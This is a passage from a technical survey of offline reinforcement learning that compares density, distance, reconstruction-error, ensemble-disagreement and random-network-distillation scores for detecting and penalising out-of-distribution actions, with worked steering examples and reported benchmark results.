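Most states have only one logged action, so a density model has to rely on data from neighboring states, which works badly where the behavior policy's action changes abruptly. Suppose a robot's logged torque is always +0.5 when a joint angle is below 0 and −0.5 when it is above 0. For an angle of 0.01, a model that averages over angles within 0.05 draws 40% of its examples from angles below 0. It therefore assigns 40% of its probability to +0.5, although the behavior policy never chooses that torque at this angle.

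Averaging over a narrower range reduces this error but leaves fewer examples. A more expressive model does not remove this trade-off. The four-mode test can't detect this problem because all its actions belong to a single state. Good results on that test therefore show that a model can represent several modes, but not that it can learn them from a real log.

### Actors that search for the model's errors

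An actor trained with a density penalty moves towards actions for which the critic overestimates value and the behavior model overestimates density. Both errors may well occur on the same actions, since both networks learn from the same log, which provides each with the least data about the same actions. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that if their flow misses the structure of the data, it can lower the critic's estimates for the wrong actions and pull the actor towards the wrong ones.

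They also tested a harder search by drawing 1, 10, 30 or 50 candidate actions from a trained actor at each step and taking the one with the highest critic estimate. Flow Q-learning, whose critic has no density penalty, did much worse with more candidates, even though its actor had learned to stay close to the data. The agent with the density penalty maintained its performance. A good density model can therefore withstand a moderate search, but 50 draws from an actor that already stays near the data are a much weaker test than a million training steps that adjust the actor to exploit whatever errors remain.

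### Behavior models that must follow new data

Density estimation becomes harder when an agent continues to learn after deployment, because the data then change during training. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studied this on HalfCheetah, using 15 expert demonstrations and 100 trajectories from a policy that imitated them. BEAR, which fits a model of the behavior policy, performed well at the end of offline training but improved very slowly online. With a looser constraint, its performance dropped at first, much as ordinary soft actor-critic's did.

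The log-likelihood that the behavior models assigned to the data also fell as new data arrived. Nair and colleagues attribute this to the model having to keep adjusting to a stream of data, and to the mixture of old and new behavior, which may have several modes. If the model assigns low density to the agent's recent actions, the constraint pulls the agent back towards older behavior and slows its progress.

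The falling likelihood is not enough to show a poor fit, because even a perfect model assigns a lower average log-density to more varied data. For a Gaussian policy with six action dimensions, doubling every standard deviation lowers that average by 6 × log 2, or about 4.2. The plot alone doesn't show how much of the fall comes from this effect.

AWAC avoids the problem by imitating weighted samples from the data without modeling their density. On tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, it did much better than ABM, a related method that needs a behavior model. AWAC's advantage was less consistent on easier locomotion tasks, where ABM matched it on one and BRAC matched it on another.

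Wu and colleagues instead froze SPOT's autoencoder after offline training and gradually reduced the penalty's weight to 20% of its initial value. Over a million online steps, SPOT's total score on the six AntMaze tasks rose from 368 to 569, while the in-sample method IQL's rose from 379 to 490. A method with an outdated density model can therefore still improve if it relies on that model less over time.

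### Five density models tested on shifted data

Tumay and colleagues compared the five types of density model in GORMPO as detectors on four datasets. One came from 379 patients with cardiogenic shock, whose hearts could not pump enough blood and had a mechanical pump to support them. The action was the pump's level. The other three were the medium-expert datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The researchers made part of the data in these three sparse by removing 22–28% of the steps, which they took from a chosen range of action sizes and rewards.

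Each test used five trajectories and a second copy of them with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a mean of μ, so it shifted every state and action value by about μ, and a larger μ made detection easier. The detector had to distinguish the normal steps from the shifted ones. Because the two groups were the same size, guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The researchers measured accuracy with the threshold at the 1st percentile of validation scores. They also measured ROC AUC, which uses no threshold and is the probability that a randomly chosen normal step has a higher density than a randomly chosen shifted one.

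| Dataset | Best detector |
|---|---|
| Medical | continuous flow, with the others close behind |
| HalfCheetah | variational autoencoder |
| Hopper | normalizing flow |
| Walker2d | normalizing flow |

Tumay and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder suits HalfCheetah's two distinct modes, while the normalizing flow better handles the many outliers in the Hopper and Walker2d data. These explanations remain guesses, because they rest on one best model per dataset and have not been tested independently. Models with better likelihoods were not reliably better detectors. On Hopper, the normalizing flow detected better than the continuous flow, even though its average negative log-likelihood was 258 and the continuous flow's was −8 (lower is better). A few steps with extreme scores can dominate an average while hardly affecting how well a model ranks the rest.

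The diffusion model had the lowest ROC AUC on the three locomotion datasets because it gave normal and shifted steps almost the same likelihood. The noise it predicted followed nearly the same standard normal distribution for both groups, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. Comparing whole groups can hide the differences between individual steps that detectors based on reconstruction error use. Summing only some of the noise levels as a shortcut may also have weakened the score.

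The kernel estimator had a high ROC AUC on the locomotion datasets but an accuracy close to chance. This can happen because a model can rank the steps well while the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose 98% of normal steps have a log-density of −1, 2% are outliers at −10, and every shifted step is at −4. The ROC AUC is 0.98. But the 1st percentile of the normal scores is −10, so a detector with its threshold there accepts every shifted step and has an accuracy of 50%. A threshold of −2.5 would give 99%. A threshold far too high would also give 50%, because it would reject both groups.

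Tumay and colleagues attribute the kernel estimator's poor accuracy to a conservative threshold. The estimator's bandwidth of 1.0 probably made the threshold harder to set, because such a wide kernel smooths away differences between nearby points. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a percentile threshold is difficult to set in high dimensions.

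The continuous flow had the opposite problem on the locomotion datasets. It rejected nearly all shifted steps but also about half of the normal ones, although a 1st-percentile threshold should reject only about 1%. The test trajectories must have scored differently from the validation data. One possible reason is that steps within a trajectory resemble each other, so five trajectories provide far fewer independent samples than their thousands of steps. A false-alarm rate set on validation data may therefore not hold for a particular run.

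### How well shifted data represent a policy's actions

These tests provide little evidence about how well a detector finds OOD actions in the narrow sense, because the noise changes the states as well. In the medical data, 72 of the 73 inputs are patient measurements and the other is the action, the pump level, so a detector that ignored the action could score almost as well as one that used it. For Hopper, 11 of the 14 inputs describe the state.

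The noise also moves all the data in the same direction, whereas an actor moves towards whichever actions its critic overestimates the value of. This makes the noise a poor test of the gaps between modes. In the steering example, noise that moved an action of −0.8 to 0, where the car collides, would also move +0.8 to 1.6, which is beyond full lock and easy to detect. A more realistic test would keep the logged states and take the actions from an actor trained without a constraint.

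The medical experiment provides direct evidence that models that detect shifted data well may not work well for training agents. The autoencoder and the diffusion model detected shifted steps nearly as well as the best model, but when used to train agents, both gave a penalty of 0 throughout the 200,000 training steps. Tumay and colleagues conclude that these models penalized the agents too little to keep them from unsafe actions, and the simulated patients were less stable as a result.

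Better detection also did not always lead to better agents. Each density penalty was added to MOBILE, which already penalizes uncertainty in its model of the environment. On Hopper, the normalizing flow was the best detector, but its agent scored 95.5, about the same as MOBILE alone (95.2). The agent with the diffusion penalty scored 113, possibly because the diffusion model's extreme likelihoods kept the penalty near its maximum and made the agent cautious everywhere. The scores are averages of only three runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 for the normalizing flow.

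Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detectors generally produce better policies except where the environment is hard to predict. Their HalfCheetah results support this only weakly, because a poor detector provided most of the benefit of the best one when they used a simpler base method with no uncertainty penalty. The score with that method was 64 without a density penalty, 86 with diffusion and 90 with the autoencoder.

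## Scoring actions by distance to the dataset

A distance score measures how far an action lies from the logged ones, regardless of how often the behavior policy would take it. Suppose a robot's controller always applied a torque of exactly 0.5 in some state. A torque of 0.501 is then outside the behavior policy's support, but a smooth critic gives both torques nearly the same value, probably correctly. Extrapolation error depends on whether the critic has data close enough to generalize from, and distance measures this closeness more directly than density does.

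### Interpolation and extrapolation

In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on a walk along a line from −10 to 10. The agent moves by up to 1 in either direction at each step, and its reward rises smoothly from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. They created several 200-step datasets, each covering different combinations of states and actions, trained TD3 on each, and compared the value estimates with measured returns. In each state, they subtracted the smallest error from all the others, leaving only the errors that could make the agent prefer the wrong action.

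The network's value estimates had low errors inside the convex hull of the data and near its edges. The convex hull contains every weighted average of the logged points, so estimating a value inside it is interpolation. Outside it, the network has to extrapolate, and the errors could be much larger.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* trained a critic on only the logged actions in each of four D4RL datasets, then searched for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. These actions had an average vector length of 95–99% of the maximum possible, compared with 62–84% for the logged actions. The estimates may still be correct, since an extreme action is sometimes the best one, but the result shows that an unconstrained actor would move toward the edge of the action space.

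Li and colleagues also prove a bound. Let x be a state-action pair, x₀ the nearest logged pair and d the distance between them. Then

|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C(√(md) + 2d)

where m is the smaller of the lengths of x and x₀, and C is a constant. The proof relies on neural tangent kernel theory, which describes networks so wide that training behaves like regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. It assumes a two-layer ReLU network of infinite width and an infinitesimally small learning rate. The critics in the experiments had three layers of 256 units, and Li and colleagues acknowledge the gap.

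The bound limits how much the estimate changes, but it doesn't limit the estimate's error. If the true value drops sharply near a logged action, an estimate that hardly changes there is inaccurate. The same formula applies inside and outside the hull, and interpolated points have the advantage only because their distance to the data cannot exceed the diameter of the dataset. In the earlier steering example, with logged actions at −0.8 and +0.8, the action that causes the collision, 0, is inside the hull but 0.8 from the nearest logged action. Full right lock, at 1, is outside the hull but only 0.2 from the nearest logged action, so its bound is tighter.

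### DOGE: average distance to the logged actions

Searching a large dataset for the nearest point is slow, so Li and colleagues' method, DOGE, trains a network g(s,a) to output a distance. For each logged state-action pair, DOGE draws 20 actions uniformly at random and trains g to predict how far each one is from the logged action. It draws them from a range three times as wide as the allowed range, since some logged actions lie at the limits of what is allowed.

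Predicting the mean minimizes squared error, so the optimal g gives the mean distance from an action to all the actions logged in that state. This function is convex in the action, so it can't have a separate local minimum for each mode of the data. It is never less than the distance to the average logged action, and outside the convex hull of the logged actions, its negative gradient points back toward the hull.

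The actor maximizes the critic's estimate while keeping the average of g at or below G, its average over the logged pairs. To enforce this, DOGE subtracts λ(g − G) from the actor's objective. The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier that rises and falls during training, like the one in BEAR. Li and colleagues keep λ between 1 and 100, so some penalty remains even when the actor satisfies the constraint. As in SPOT, the constraint applies only to an average over states.

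At the obstacle, where the two logged actions are equally common, the optimal score for steering x is

g(x) = ½|x − 0.8| + ½|x + 0.8|

Moving from one logged action towards the other increases the distance to the first by as much as it reduces the distance to the second, so the score is 0.8 at both actions and everywhere between them. It rises only outside that range, reaching 1.0 at full lock. Any threshold that accepts the logged actions therefore also accepts the action between them that causes the collision.

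If the logged actions scatter around each mode with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is about 0.84 at the center of each mode and 0.80 at the collision, so the collision looks slightly more normal than the modes. The failure is clearer in the four-mode data that Chae and colleagues used. With modes at (±0.5, ±0.5), the score is about 0.85 at each mode and 0.71 in the empty center.

DOGE can also reject logged actions. Suppose 75% of the drivers steered right and 25% left. The score is 0.4 at +0.8 and 1.2 at −0.8, and G is 0.6. Applied to this state alone, the threshold accepts all actions from +0.4 to +1.0 and rejects the left turns, much as a distribution constraint would.

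As a penalty, however, g has an advantage over the squared error in TD3+BC. Because g is flat between the two equally common modes, any slope in the critic moves the actor all the way to a logged action. The actor stops there as long as the slope is less than λ, whereas with TD3+BC it stops there only at one particular slope. DOGE therefore works at the obstacle if the critic assigns a higher value to one side, but its penalty does not keep the actor out of the middle if the critic overestimates the value there.

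DOGE's performance depends on the threshold G. On Hopper's medium data, it scored 99 with the default G, 45 when Li and colleagues set G to the 30th percentile of the logged distances, and 33 when they set it to the maximum. When they removed parts of the AntMaze data, DOGE lost less of its performance than the other methods did.

### PRDC: distance to the nearest logged pair

Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the distance to the nearest logged pair instead of the average distance. Their method, PRDC, searches over states and actions together:

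d(s,a) = min √(β²‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖a − â‖²)

The minimum runs over all logged pairs (ŝ,â), and the number β (not the behavior policy here) sets how much a difference in state counts. If the log contains the obstacle state itself, the two scores compare as follows:

| Steering action | Average distance (DOGE) | Nearest distance (PRDC) |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.8, logged | 0.8 | 0 |
| ±0.4, edge of the obstacle | 0.8 | 0.4 |
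| 0, collision | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ±1, full lock | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A threshold just below 0.4 on the nearest distance rejects every collision and accepts every logged action. PRDC adds the distance to the actor's loss rather than using a threshold. This pulls the actor towards the closer logged action. An actor that starts at −0.3 therefore moves to −0.8 and stays there even if +0.8 is better, unless the critic's slope is steep enough to overcome the penalty.

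The weight β determines how close a logged state must be to the current one for its actions to count as nearby. Suppose the only action logged in the current state is −0.8, a state 0.1 away has a logged action of +0.8, and the actor proposes +0.7. With β = 2, the neighboring state-action pair is nearest, at a distance of about 0.22, so the actor can stay near +0.7. With β = 1,000, the neighboring state counts as 100 away, so the penalty pulls the actor towards −0.8 and PRDC becomes imitation. With β near 0, the state hardly matters, and an action gets a small penalty if it is close to one logged in any state. On Hopper's medium data, PRDC did well with β at 1, 2 or 5 and badly at 0.1 and 1,000. On random data, where imitation works poorly, smaller values did better.

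Ran and colleagues tested borrowing actions from nearby states on a line of 102 cells with a goal near the right-hand end. In their hardest dataset, every logged action in the even-numbered cells goes left, and only 1% of those in the odd-numbered cells go right. PRDC still learned to go right everywhere, whereas TD3+BC learned to go left everywhere even on an easier dataset. In an even-numbered cell, going right is at distance β from the logged pair "next cell, right" and distance 2 from "same cell, left", so PRDC can borrow the right-hand move only if β is below 2.

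Moving right from an even-numbered position is an OOD action because the dataset has no example of it. It succeeds because moving right has the same effect everywhere on this line. If there were a pit to the right of each even-numbered position, the distances would be the same, so PRDC could not detect the danger.

The theory behind PRDC assumes that such surprises do not happen. It bounds the difference between the critic's estimates for the actor's action and a logged one, provided that the critic and the behavior policy both change gradually from state to state. The proof also treats the behavior policy as having one action per state. Without this assumption, the bound would imply that left and right have equal values at the obstacle, where an actor can have a distance of 0.

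PRDC finds neighbors with a k-d tree, which divides the dataset into nested regions so that a search can skip most of them. Average search time grows with the number of dimensions times the logarithm of the dataset's size. On Hopper's medium data, PRDC trained faster than CQL, but Ran and colleagues warn that the search may become a bottleneck with images or larger datasets. DOGE computes each score with one network pass, regardless of the dataset's size.

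They also tried pulling the actor towards the average action of the two or four nearest neighbors. This rarely helped and made training much less stable. They suspect some of the neighbors' actions were poor. Mode averaging may also have contributed.

### Convex hulls and neighborhoods

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, argue that a critic can safely generalize to the convex hull of the logged state-action pairs and to a surrounding band of width r. They suggest setting r to the largest distance between any point in the hull and its nearest logged pair. For the steering actions alone, the hull runs from −0.8 to 0.8 and r is 0.8, so the region runs from −1.6 to 1.6 and includes every possible steering action.

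Their two safety guarantees are similarly permissive. One carries over DOGE's bound. The other is that a continuous critic is uniformly continuous in this region, so sufficiently small changes in the input produce small changes in the estimate. This holds for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, including a critic whose estimates are far too high.

Yao and colleagues consider computing the region exactly impractical and unnecessary, so their algorithm, SQOG, adds noise of up to 0.5 to each logged action and trains the critic to give the noisy action the same value as the original. On a simulated double pendulum, SQOG's estimates for unlogged actions were closer to the measured returns than TD3+BC's. At the obstacle, though, noise can turn +0.8 into 0.35, and SQOG would train the critic to value this collision as highly as a safe pass.

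*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025) also gives unlogged actions the values of nearby logged ones, but subtracts the squared distance, so a nearby logged action always scores higher than the unlogged one. The paper proves that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the best policy under these values chooses only actions in the data.

The neighborhood constraint that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2025 restricts the Bellman target to balls around the actions logged in the next state. Their algorithm, ANQ, needs no search because it starts from each logged action:

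1. An auxiliary network shifts the logged action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. A penalty on the length of the shift keeps it short.
2. A value network learns approximately the highest estimate among the shifted actions in each state. Its squared-error loss weights errors more heavily when the network's output is too low.
3. The critic uses this value in its targets.

The intended radius is ε·exp(−αA), where A is the logged action's advantage and α sets how strongly the radius depends on it. With α = 1, an action with an advantage of −1 gets a radius of 2.7ε, and one with an advantage of +1 gets 0.37ε. The search is therefore wider around poor actions, where there is more to gain, than around good ones. On mixtures of random and expert data, this did better than a uniform radius. The wider search is also riskier, since a ball of radius 0.5 around a poor left turn at −0.8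 includes actions that cause collisions.

Mao and colleagues point out that penalizing the actor, as TD3+BC and PRDC do, can't guarantee that the actions used in the value targets stay near logged ones. ANQ avoids this problem by keeping the actor out of the targets. But it trains the actor separately, by weighted squared error towards the shifted actions, which allows mode averaging. The agent can therefore still take an OOD action even when the constraint protects the value estimates.

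| Method | Nine locomotion datasets | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT (density) | 773 | 360 |
| DOGE | 729 | 403 |
| PRDC | 811 | 455 |
| SQOG | 789 | not reported |
| ANQ | 808 | 442 |

DOGE, PRDC and ANQ all beat SPOT on AntMaze, where the logged data are narrow. ANQ's lead over SPOT grew when Mao and colleagues discarded part of the AntMaze data, as one would expect if density models degrade more when data are scarce. The locomotion totals are weaker evidence because larger networks, more critics and tuning can raise them just as much, as TD3+BC's results showed.

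### Units, dimensions and sudden changes

Euclidean distance depends on the units of each action dimension. If a car's log records steering from −1 to 1 and braking from 0 to 100%, a difference of one percentage point in braking adds more to the distance than a steering difference of 0.8, even when that steering difference separates a safe pass from a collision. Rescaling every dimension to the same range removes the dependence on units, but changes of the same size can still have different effects. For example, a small change in one joint may topple a robot that would tolerate a large change in another.

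Distances become less informative as the number of action dimensions grows. For two actions drawn uniformly at random, the standard deviation of the distance between them is about 71% of its mean in one dimension but only 12% in 24, so near and far points are harder to tell apart. Small deviations also add up, so an error of 0.1 in each of 24 joints gives the same distance as an error of 0.49 in one joint.

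In a joint search over states and actions, the state can contribute more to the distance than the action. Hopper has 11 state dimensions and three action dimensions. With β = 2, a difference of 0.3 in every state dimension adds about as much distance as moving one torque from its lower limit to its upper limit. When states are images, Ran and colleagues expect them to dominate the distance so much that PRDC reduces to imitation, and they suggest measuring distance in a learned, lower-dimensional representation.

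A limit on average distance can also allow a few large departures. *ReFORM* makes this objection to the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one policy into another. An agent that steers every action 0.1 closer to the center is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the logged drivers, but so is an agent that copies them 87.5% of the time and otherwise drives straight into the obstacle.

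Distance to the dataset is harder to rely on when a small change in action can abruptly change what happens next. The analyses of PRDC and ANQ rule this out by assuming that the probabilities of the next states change by at most K times the change in the action. Under this assumption, Mao and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within a distance ε of the logged actions, the distribution of states it visits differs from that of some policy that uses only logged actions by at most γKε/(2(1 − γ)), on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, this bound is below 1 only when ε is below about 0.02, so the guarantee is useful only for very small neighborhoods.

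At the edge of an obstacle, no finite K is large enough. Suppose the log shows one driver passing safely with a steering value of 0.45. Steering at 0.39 hits the obstacle and steering at 0.51 does not, but both are 0.06 from the logged action, so a distance score gives them the same score. A log of only safe passes does not show where the edge is. If the log also included a collision near 0.39, the critic could learn the low value directly, but a nearest-neighbor score would treat steering into the obstacle as a familiar action.

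## Reconstruction error, ensemble disagreement and prediction error as scores

Three other scores rely on neural networks making larger errors, or disagreeing more with each other, on inputs unlike their training data. They don't require an explicit density or a search for nearby logged actions.

### DOSER: adding noise to an action and removing it

DOSER, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Penalization*, trains a diffusion model to recover logged actions from noisy copies, given the state. To score an action a in state s, it takes four steps:

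1. It draws a noise level σ at random from the range used in training.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a.
3. It passes the noisy action and s through the network once, which gives a reconstruction â.
4. It flags a as OOD if the distance between a and â exceeds a threshold.

The network has learned to move noisy inputs towards logged actions, so it should return a logged action to roughly where it started and move an unlogged one elsewhere. As with diffusion policies, the reconstruction depends on the noise level. In the steering example, a perfect denoiser would produce these average errors:

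| Noise level | Logged action (+0.8) | Collision (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

With a little noise, the denoiser moves the colliding action to one of the two modes, and the resulting large error makes the action detectable. With a lot of noise, it returns an action near the middle of the two modes, so the colliding action has a lower error than the logged one. DOSER's noise levels range from 0.02 to 80 and center on 0.5. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating the error at several random noise levels instead of a fixed one.

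The threshold is a percentile of the errors on the training data. Wang and colleagues use the 99th percentile for varied datasets and the 80th for most of the narrow ones, such as HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. The 80th-percentile threshold flags a fifth of all logged actions as OOD.

### How well DOSER's detector works

Wang and colleagues first tested the detector on a line from −10 to 10. The agent moves by up to 1 per step, and its reward is higher the closer it is to 0. They built two datasets of 500,000 steps by adding random noise to the best action, up to 0.05 in one and up to 0.5 in the other. They then compared DOSER's score with three others at every combination of position and step:

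- the disagreement between five models that predict the next state;
- the variation in a critic's output under dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the network's units on each of 20 passes;
- the reconstruction error of a conditional variational autoencoder.

Only the diffusion model separated logged from unlogged actions across the whole space. The autoencoder came second, and the ensemble of five models often rated unlogged actions as familiar. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ensembles failing to distinguish a lack of data from randomness in the environment. A simpler explanation may be that the next position is just the current position plus the step, so networks can learn this sum from a few examples and agree on steps absent from their training data. Their agreement would then be justified, even though those actions are missing from the log. The test also provides little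 evidence about data with several modes, because almost every position has a single best step.

A test on D4RL used 5,000 logged state-action pairs and added Gaussian noise to the actions but not the states. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the detector flagged 0.9% of the original actions.

| Standard deviation of the noise | OOD actions detected | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.964 |
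| 1 | 97% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.000 |

The first row is the most relevant. For a robot with six motor commands between −1 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would push at least 90% of actions outside the allowed range, so no actor could choose them. At 0.5, the detector missed 42% of the noisy actions, even though it ranked them well.

Another test trained the model on one D4RL dataset and treated a second dataset for the same robot as OOD. Reconstruction errors were clearly larger on the second dataset, but the OOD labels were imprecise. For HalfCheetah, the model was trained on medium data, and the data labeled OOD were medium-expert, half of which come from a medium policy.

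In a direct comparison on D4RL's locomotion tasks, the diffusion model outperformed an autoencoder's reconstruction error on every dataset. Published scores suggest a smaller advantage. When DOSER penalized every flagged action equally, it totaled 824 on the nine locomotion datasets. SVR, which identifies the support with an autoencoder and also penalizes everything outside it, totaled 823. DOSER's full version, which penalizes only the flagged actions it predicts to be harmful and rewards the rest, reached 839.

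### Why another diffusion model detected poorly

Tumay and colleagues found that their diffusion model gave normal and shifted steps almost the same likelihood, which seems to conflict with DOSER's results. Yet likelihood and reconstruction error are closely related. Each term in a diffusion model's likelihood bound is a weighted squared reconstruction error at one noise level. Wang and colleagues also found that their score closely tracks likelihood. Its correlation with the negative log-likelihood was 0.97 on a mixture of four Gaussians, where the true density is known. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, its correlation with an autoencoder's estimate of the negative log-likelihood was 0.78.

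The choice between reconstruction and likelihood is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict by itself. How a method combines noise levels may matter more, since some levels can rank actions in the wrong order and Tumay and colleagues summed only a few noise levels.

Their diagnosis was that the model predicted nearly the same distribution of noise for both groups, but reconstruction error could still be useful. Suppose all logged actions in a state are close to 0.2, the detector scores an action of 0.7, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 5. A good denoiser returns about 0.2 and treats the extra 0.5 as noise. The predicted noise shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to see when comparing distributions, but the reconstruction error is about 0.5 for every noise sample.

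The models also differ in their inputs. DOSER adds noise to the action alone and conditions on the state. In GORMPO's joint model, most inputs describe the next state, so an odd action in an ordinary state changes only a small part of the score. This is a good reason to prefer a conditional model for detecting OOD actions. But this difference can't explain the poor separation in GORMPO's test, which shifted every input.

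DOSER's test data favored its detector. The artificial OOD actions were logged actions plus Gaussian noise, which a denoiser learns to remove. GORMPO's test shifted whole trajectories in one direction. Neither group tested its detector on the other's data, so the cause of the difference in results is uncertain.

### Disagreement between critics

Critics that start from different random weights end up with similar value estimates for logged actions, because training moves them all towards similar targets. Their estimates for other actions can still differ, so the spread of the estimates can serve as a novelty score. Unlike reconstruction error, this score measures uncertainty about an action's value, so an unlogged action scores low if the critics' estimates for it are similar.

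An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use this spread without computing it. Their method, SAC-N, is soft actor-critic with N critics instead of the usual two. It uses the lowest of the N estimates both in the Bellman target and when training the actor. If the estimates for an action follow a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is

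m − c(N)σ

where c is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten, 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500. The value for ten critics mirrors the earlier example, in which the highest of ten noisy estimates was too high by 1.54 standard deviations.

Suppose the critics' estimates average 50 for a logged action, with a standard deviation of 1, and 60 for an unlogged one, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected minimum of two critics is 49.4 for the logged action and 54.4 for the unlogged one, so the actor would still choose the unlogged action. With ten critics, the expected minimums are 48.5 and 44.6, so the actor would choose the logged action.

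On HalfCheetah's medium data, the estimates of ten critics varied more for random actions than for logged ones throughout training. SAC-N scored a total of 834 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 773 for SPOT, but it trained for three times as many steps.

### Ensemble size and cost

The number of critics that SAC-N needs varies greatly between tasks. An and colleagues traced this to critics whose estimates slope in similar directions around the logged actions. If two critics both give a logged action a value of 10 but have slopes of 3 and 3.1, their estimates differ by only 0.05 at a distance of 0.5, even if both are far too high. Adding critics increases the penalty slowly. The penalty is roughly c times the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and going from ten critics to 500 only doubles c.

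The paper's second method, EDAC, adds a training term that penalizes similarity between the critics' slopes at logged actions. This makes the critics' disagreement grow with distance from the data in every direction, so EDAC's disagreement penalty behaves partly like a distance score.

| Robot | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20, or 100 on expert data | 10 |
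| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |

EDAC's scores totaled 841 on the nine locomotion datasets. On Walker2d's expert data, the standard deviation of its critics' estimates was 10.5 for random actions and 1.2 for logged ones. An and colleagues also tried directly rewarding disagreement on the logged actions. This raised the standard deviation for both random and logged actions, and the agent failed because its value estimates either exploded or became far too low.

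Using many critics slows training less than their number suggests, because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. On Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 21 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory with ordinary soft actor-critic, 44 seconds and 5.1 gigabytes with 500 critics, and 31 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes with EDAC. EDAC does not always save memory, because it needs a gradient for every critic. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports that on a four-legged robot with many inputs, EDAC used more memory than SAC-N with a larger ensemble. It also reports that with larger training batches, smaller ensembles are enough without an extra term.

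Zhang and colleagues' pessimistic auxiliary policy uses only the two critics that most actor-critic methods already have. It takes half the difference between their estimates as the uncertainty and subtracts this from their average, which gives the lower estimate. It then moves the actor's action a short distance in the direction that raises this lower estimate. This adds little computation, but two critics can agree by chance. If estimates for an action have a standard deviation of 10, two of them fall within 2 of each other about 11% of the time, and an actor searching for high values may find such cases.

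### Dropout and bootstrapped critics

Dropout can produce many estimates from one network. UWAC, which builds on BEAR, keeps dropout on when it evaluates actions and gives actions less weight in training when their estimates vary more. When An and colleagues reproduced UWAC on 18 locomotion datasets, its average score was 51, compared with 52 for BEAR, 50 for imitation and 84.5 for SAC-N. In that comparison, the uncertainty weights did not improve on BEAR's score.

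Pessimistic bootstrapping (PBRL) again uses separate critics. "Bootstrapping" here has its statistical meaning of estimating uncertainty from repeated fits. PBRL subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from the next state's value, so the penalty's strength can be set directly, whereas in SAC-N it depends on the number of critics. PBRL also applies the penalty to actions sampled from the current policy, so the critics are trained on actions outside the logged data.

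### Why independent targets matter

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics towards the same pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves that this can make the final estimates optimistic.

The problem comes from the way a network generalizes. Suppose the uncertainty penalty is 1 at pair A and 4 at pair B, and that lowering B's target by 1 raises the network's estimate at A by 0.4. Lowering B's target by 4 then raises A's estimate by 1.6. This exceeds A's own penalty of 1, so A gets a net bonus of 0.6.

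The MSG method gives each critic a target based on that critic's own estimate of the next state's value. Differences between the critics can then grow or cancel as they spread from state to state. MSG subtracts the standard deviation of the critics' estimates from their average only when training the actor. Since a standard deviation can't be negative, this penalty never raises the value above the average.

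The proof covers infinitely wide networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues also simulated 1,000 small random datasets with linear critics, and the shared targets produced a bonus in 221 of them. They designed these examples to show the flaw, so the figure doesn't indicate how often it occurs in practice.

SAC-N and EDAC do well on locomotion despite their shared targets. On AntMaze, MSG scored a total of 502, while *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports that neither SAC-N nor EDAC scored above zero. This fits the argument for independent targets, but MSG's result also relied on imitating the logged actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles developed for supervised learning to use less compute than separate networks did not match MSG on the harder tasks.

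### Lack of data and random outcomes

A novelty score should rise when data are scarce (epistemic uncertainty) but not when outcomes are random (aleatoric uncertainty). Suppose the log contains 10,000 examples of an action that gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each outcome is unpredictable, but the average can be estimated to within about 0.5. Critics trained on squared error learn the average, so their estimates should all be close to 50. A model trained to predict the spread of outcomes would predict a large spread, and a detector that used this spread as its score would wrongly flag the action despite its 10,000 examples.

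However, critics can agree and still be wrong, because disagreement detects only the errors they do not share. If the log contains only four examples of the action and all four earned a reward of 100, every critic learns a value near 100. Training each critic on a different random sample of the log doesn't help, because no sample can include a failure of that action. Critics with the same architecture may also extrapolate in the same way, for instance by continuing an upward slope past the edge of the data.

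### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) measures how well one network predicts the output of another. The first network, called the prior, has random weights that never change. It turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, f̄(s,a). The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce this output for the logged pairs. The novelty score is the squared prediction error:

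b(s,a) = ‖f(s,a) − f̄(s,a)‖²

The predictor should have low error on pairs similar to the logged ones and high error on others. Because the prior's output depends only on the state and the action, random rewards or transitions can't raise the error at a given pair. The method needs only two extra networks, which it trains once and then freezes.

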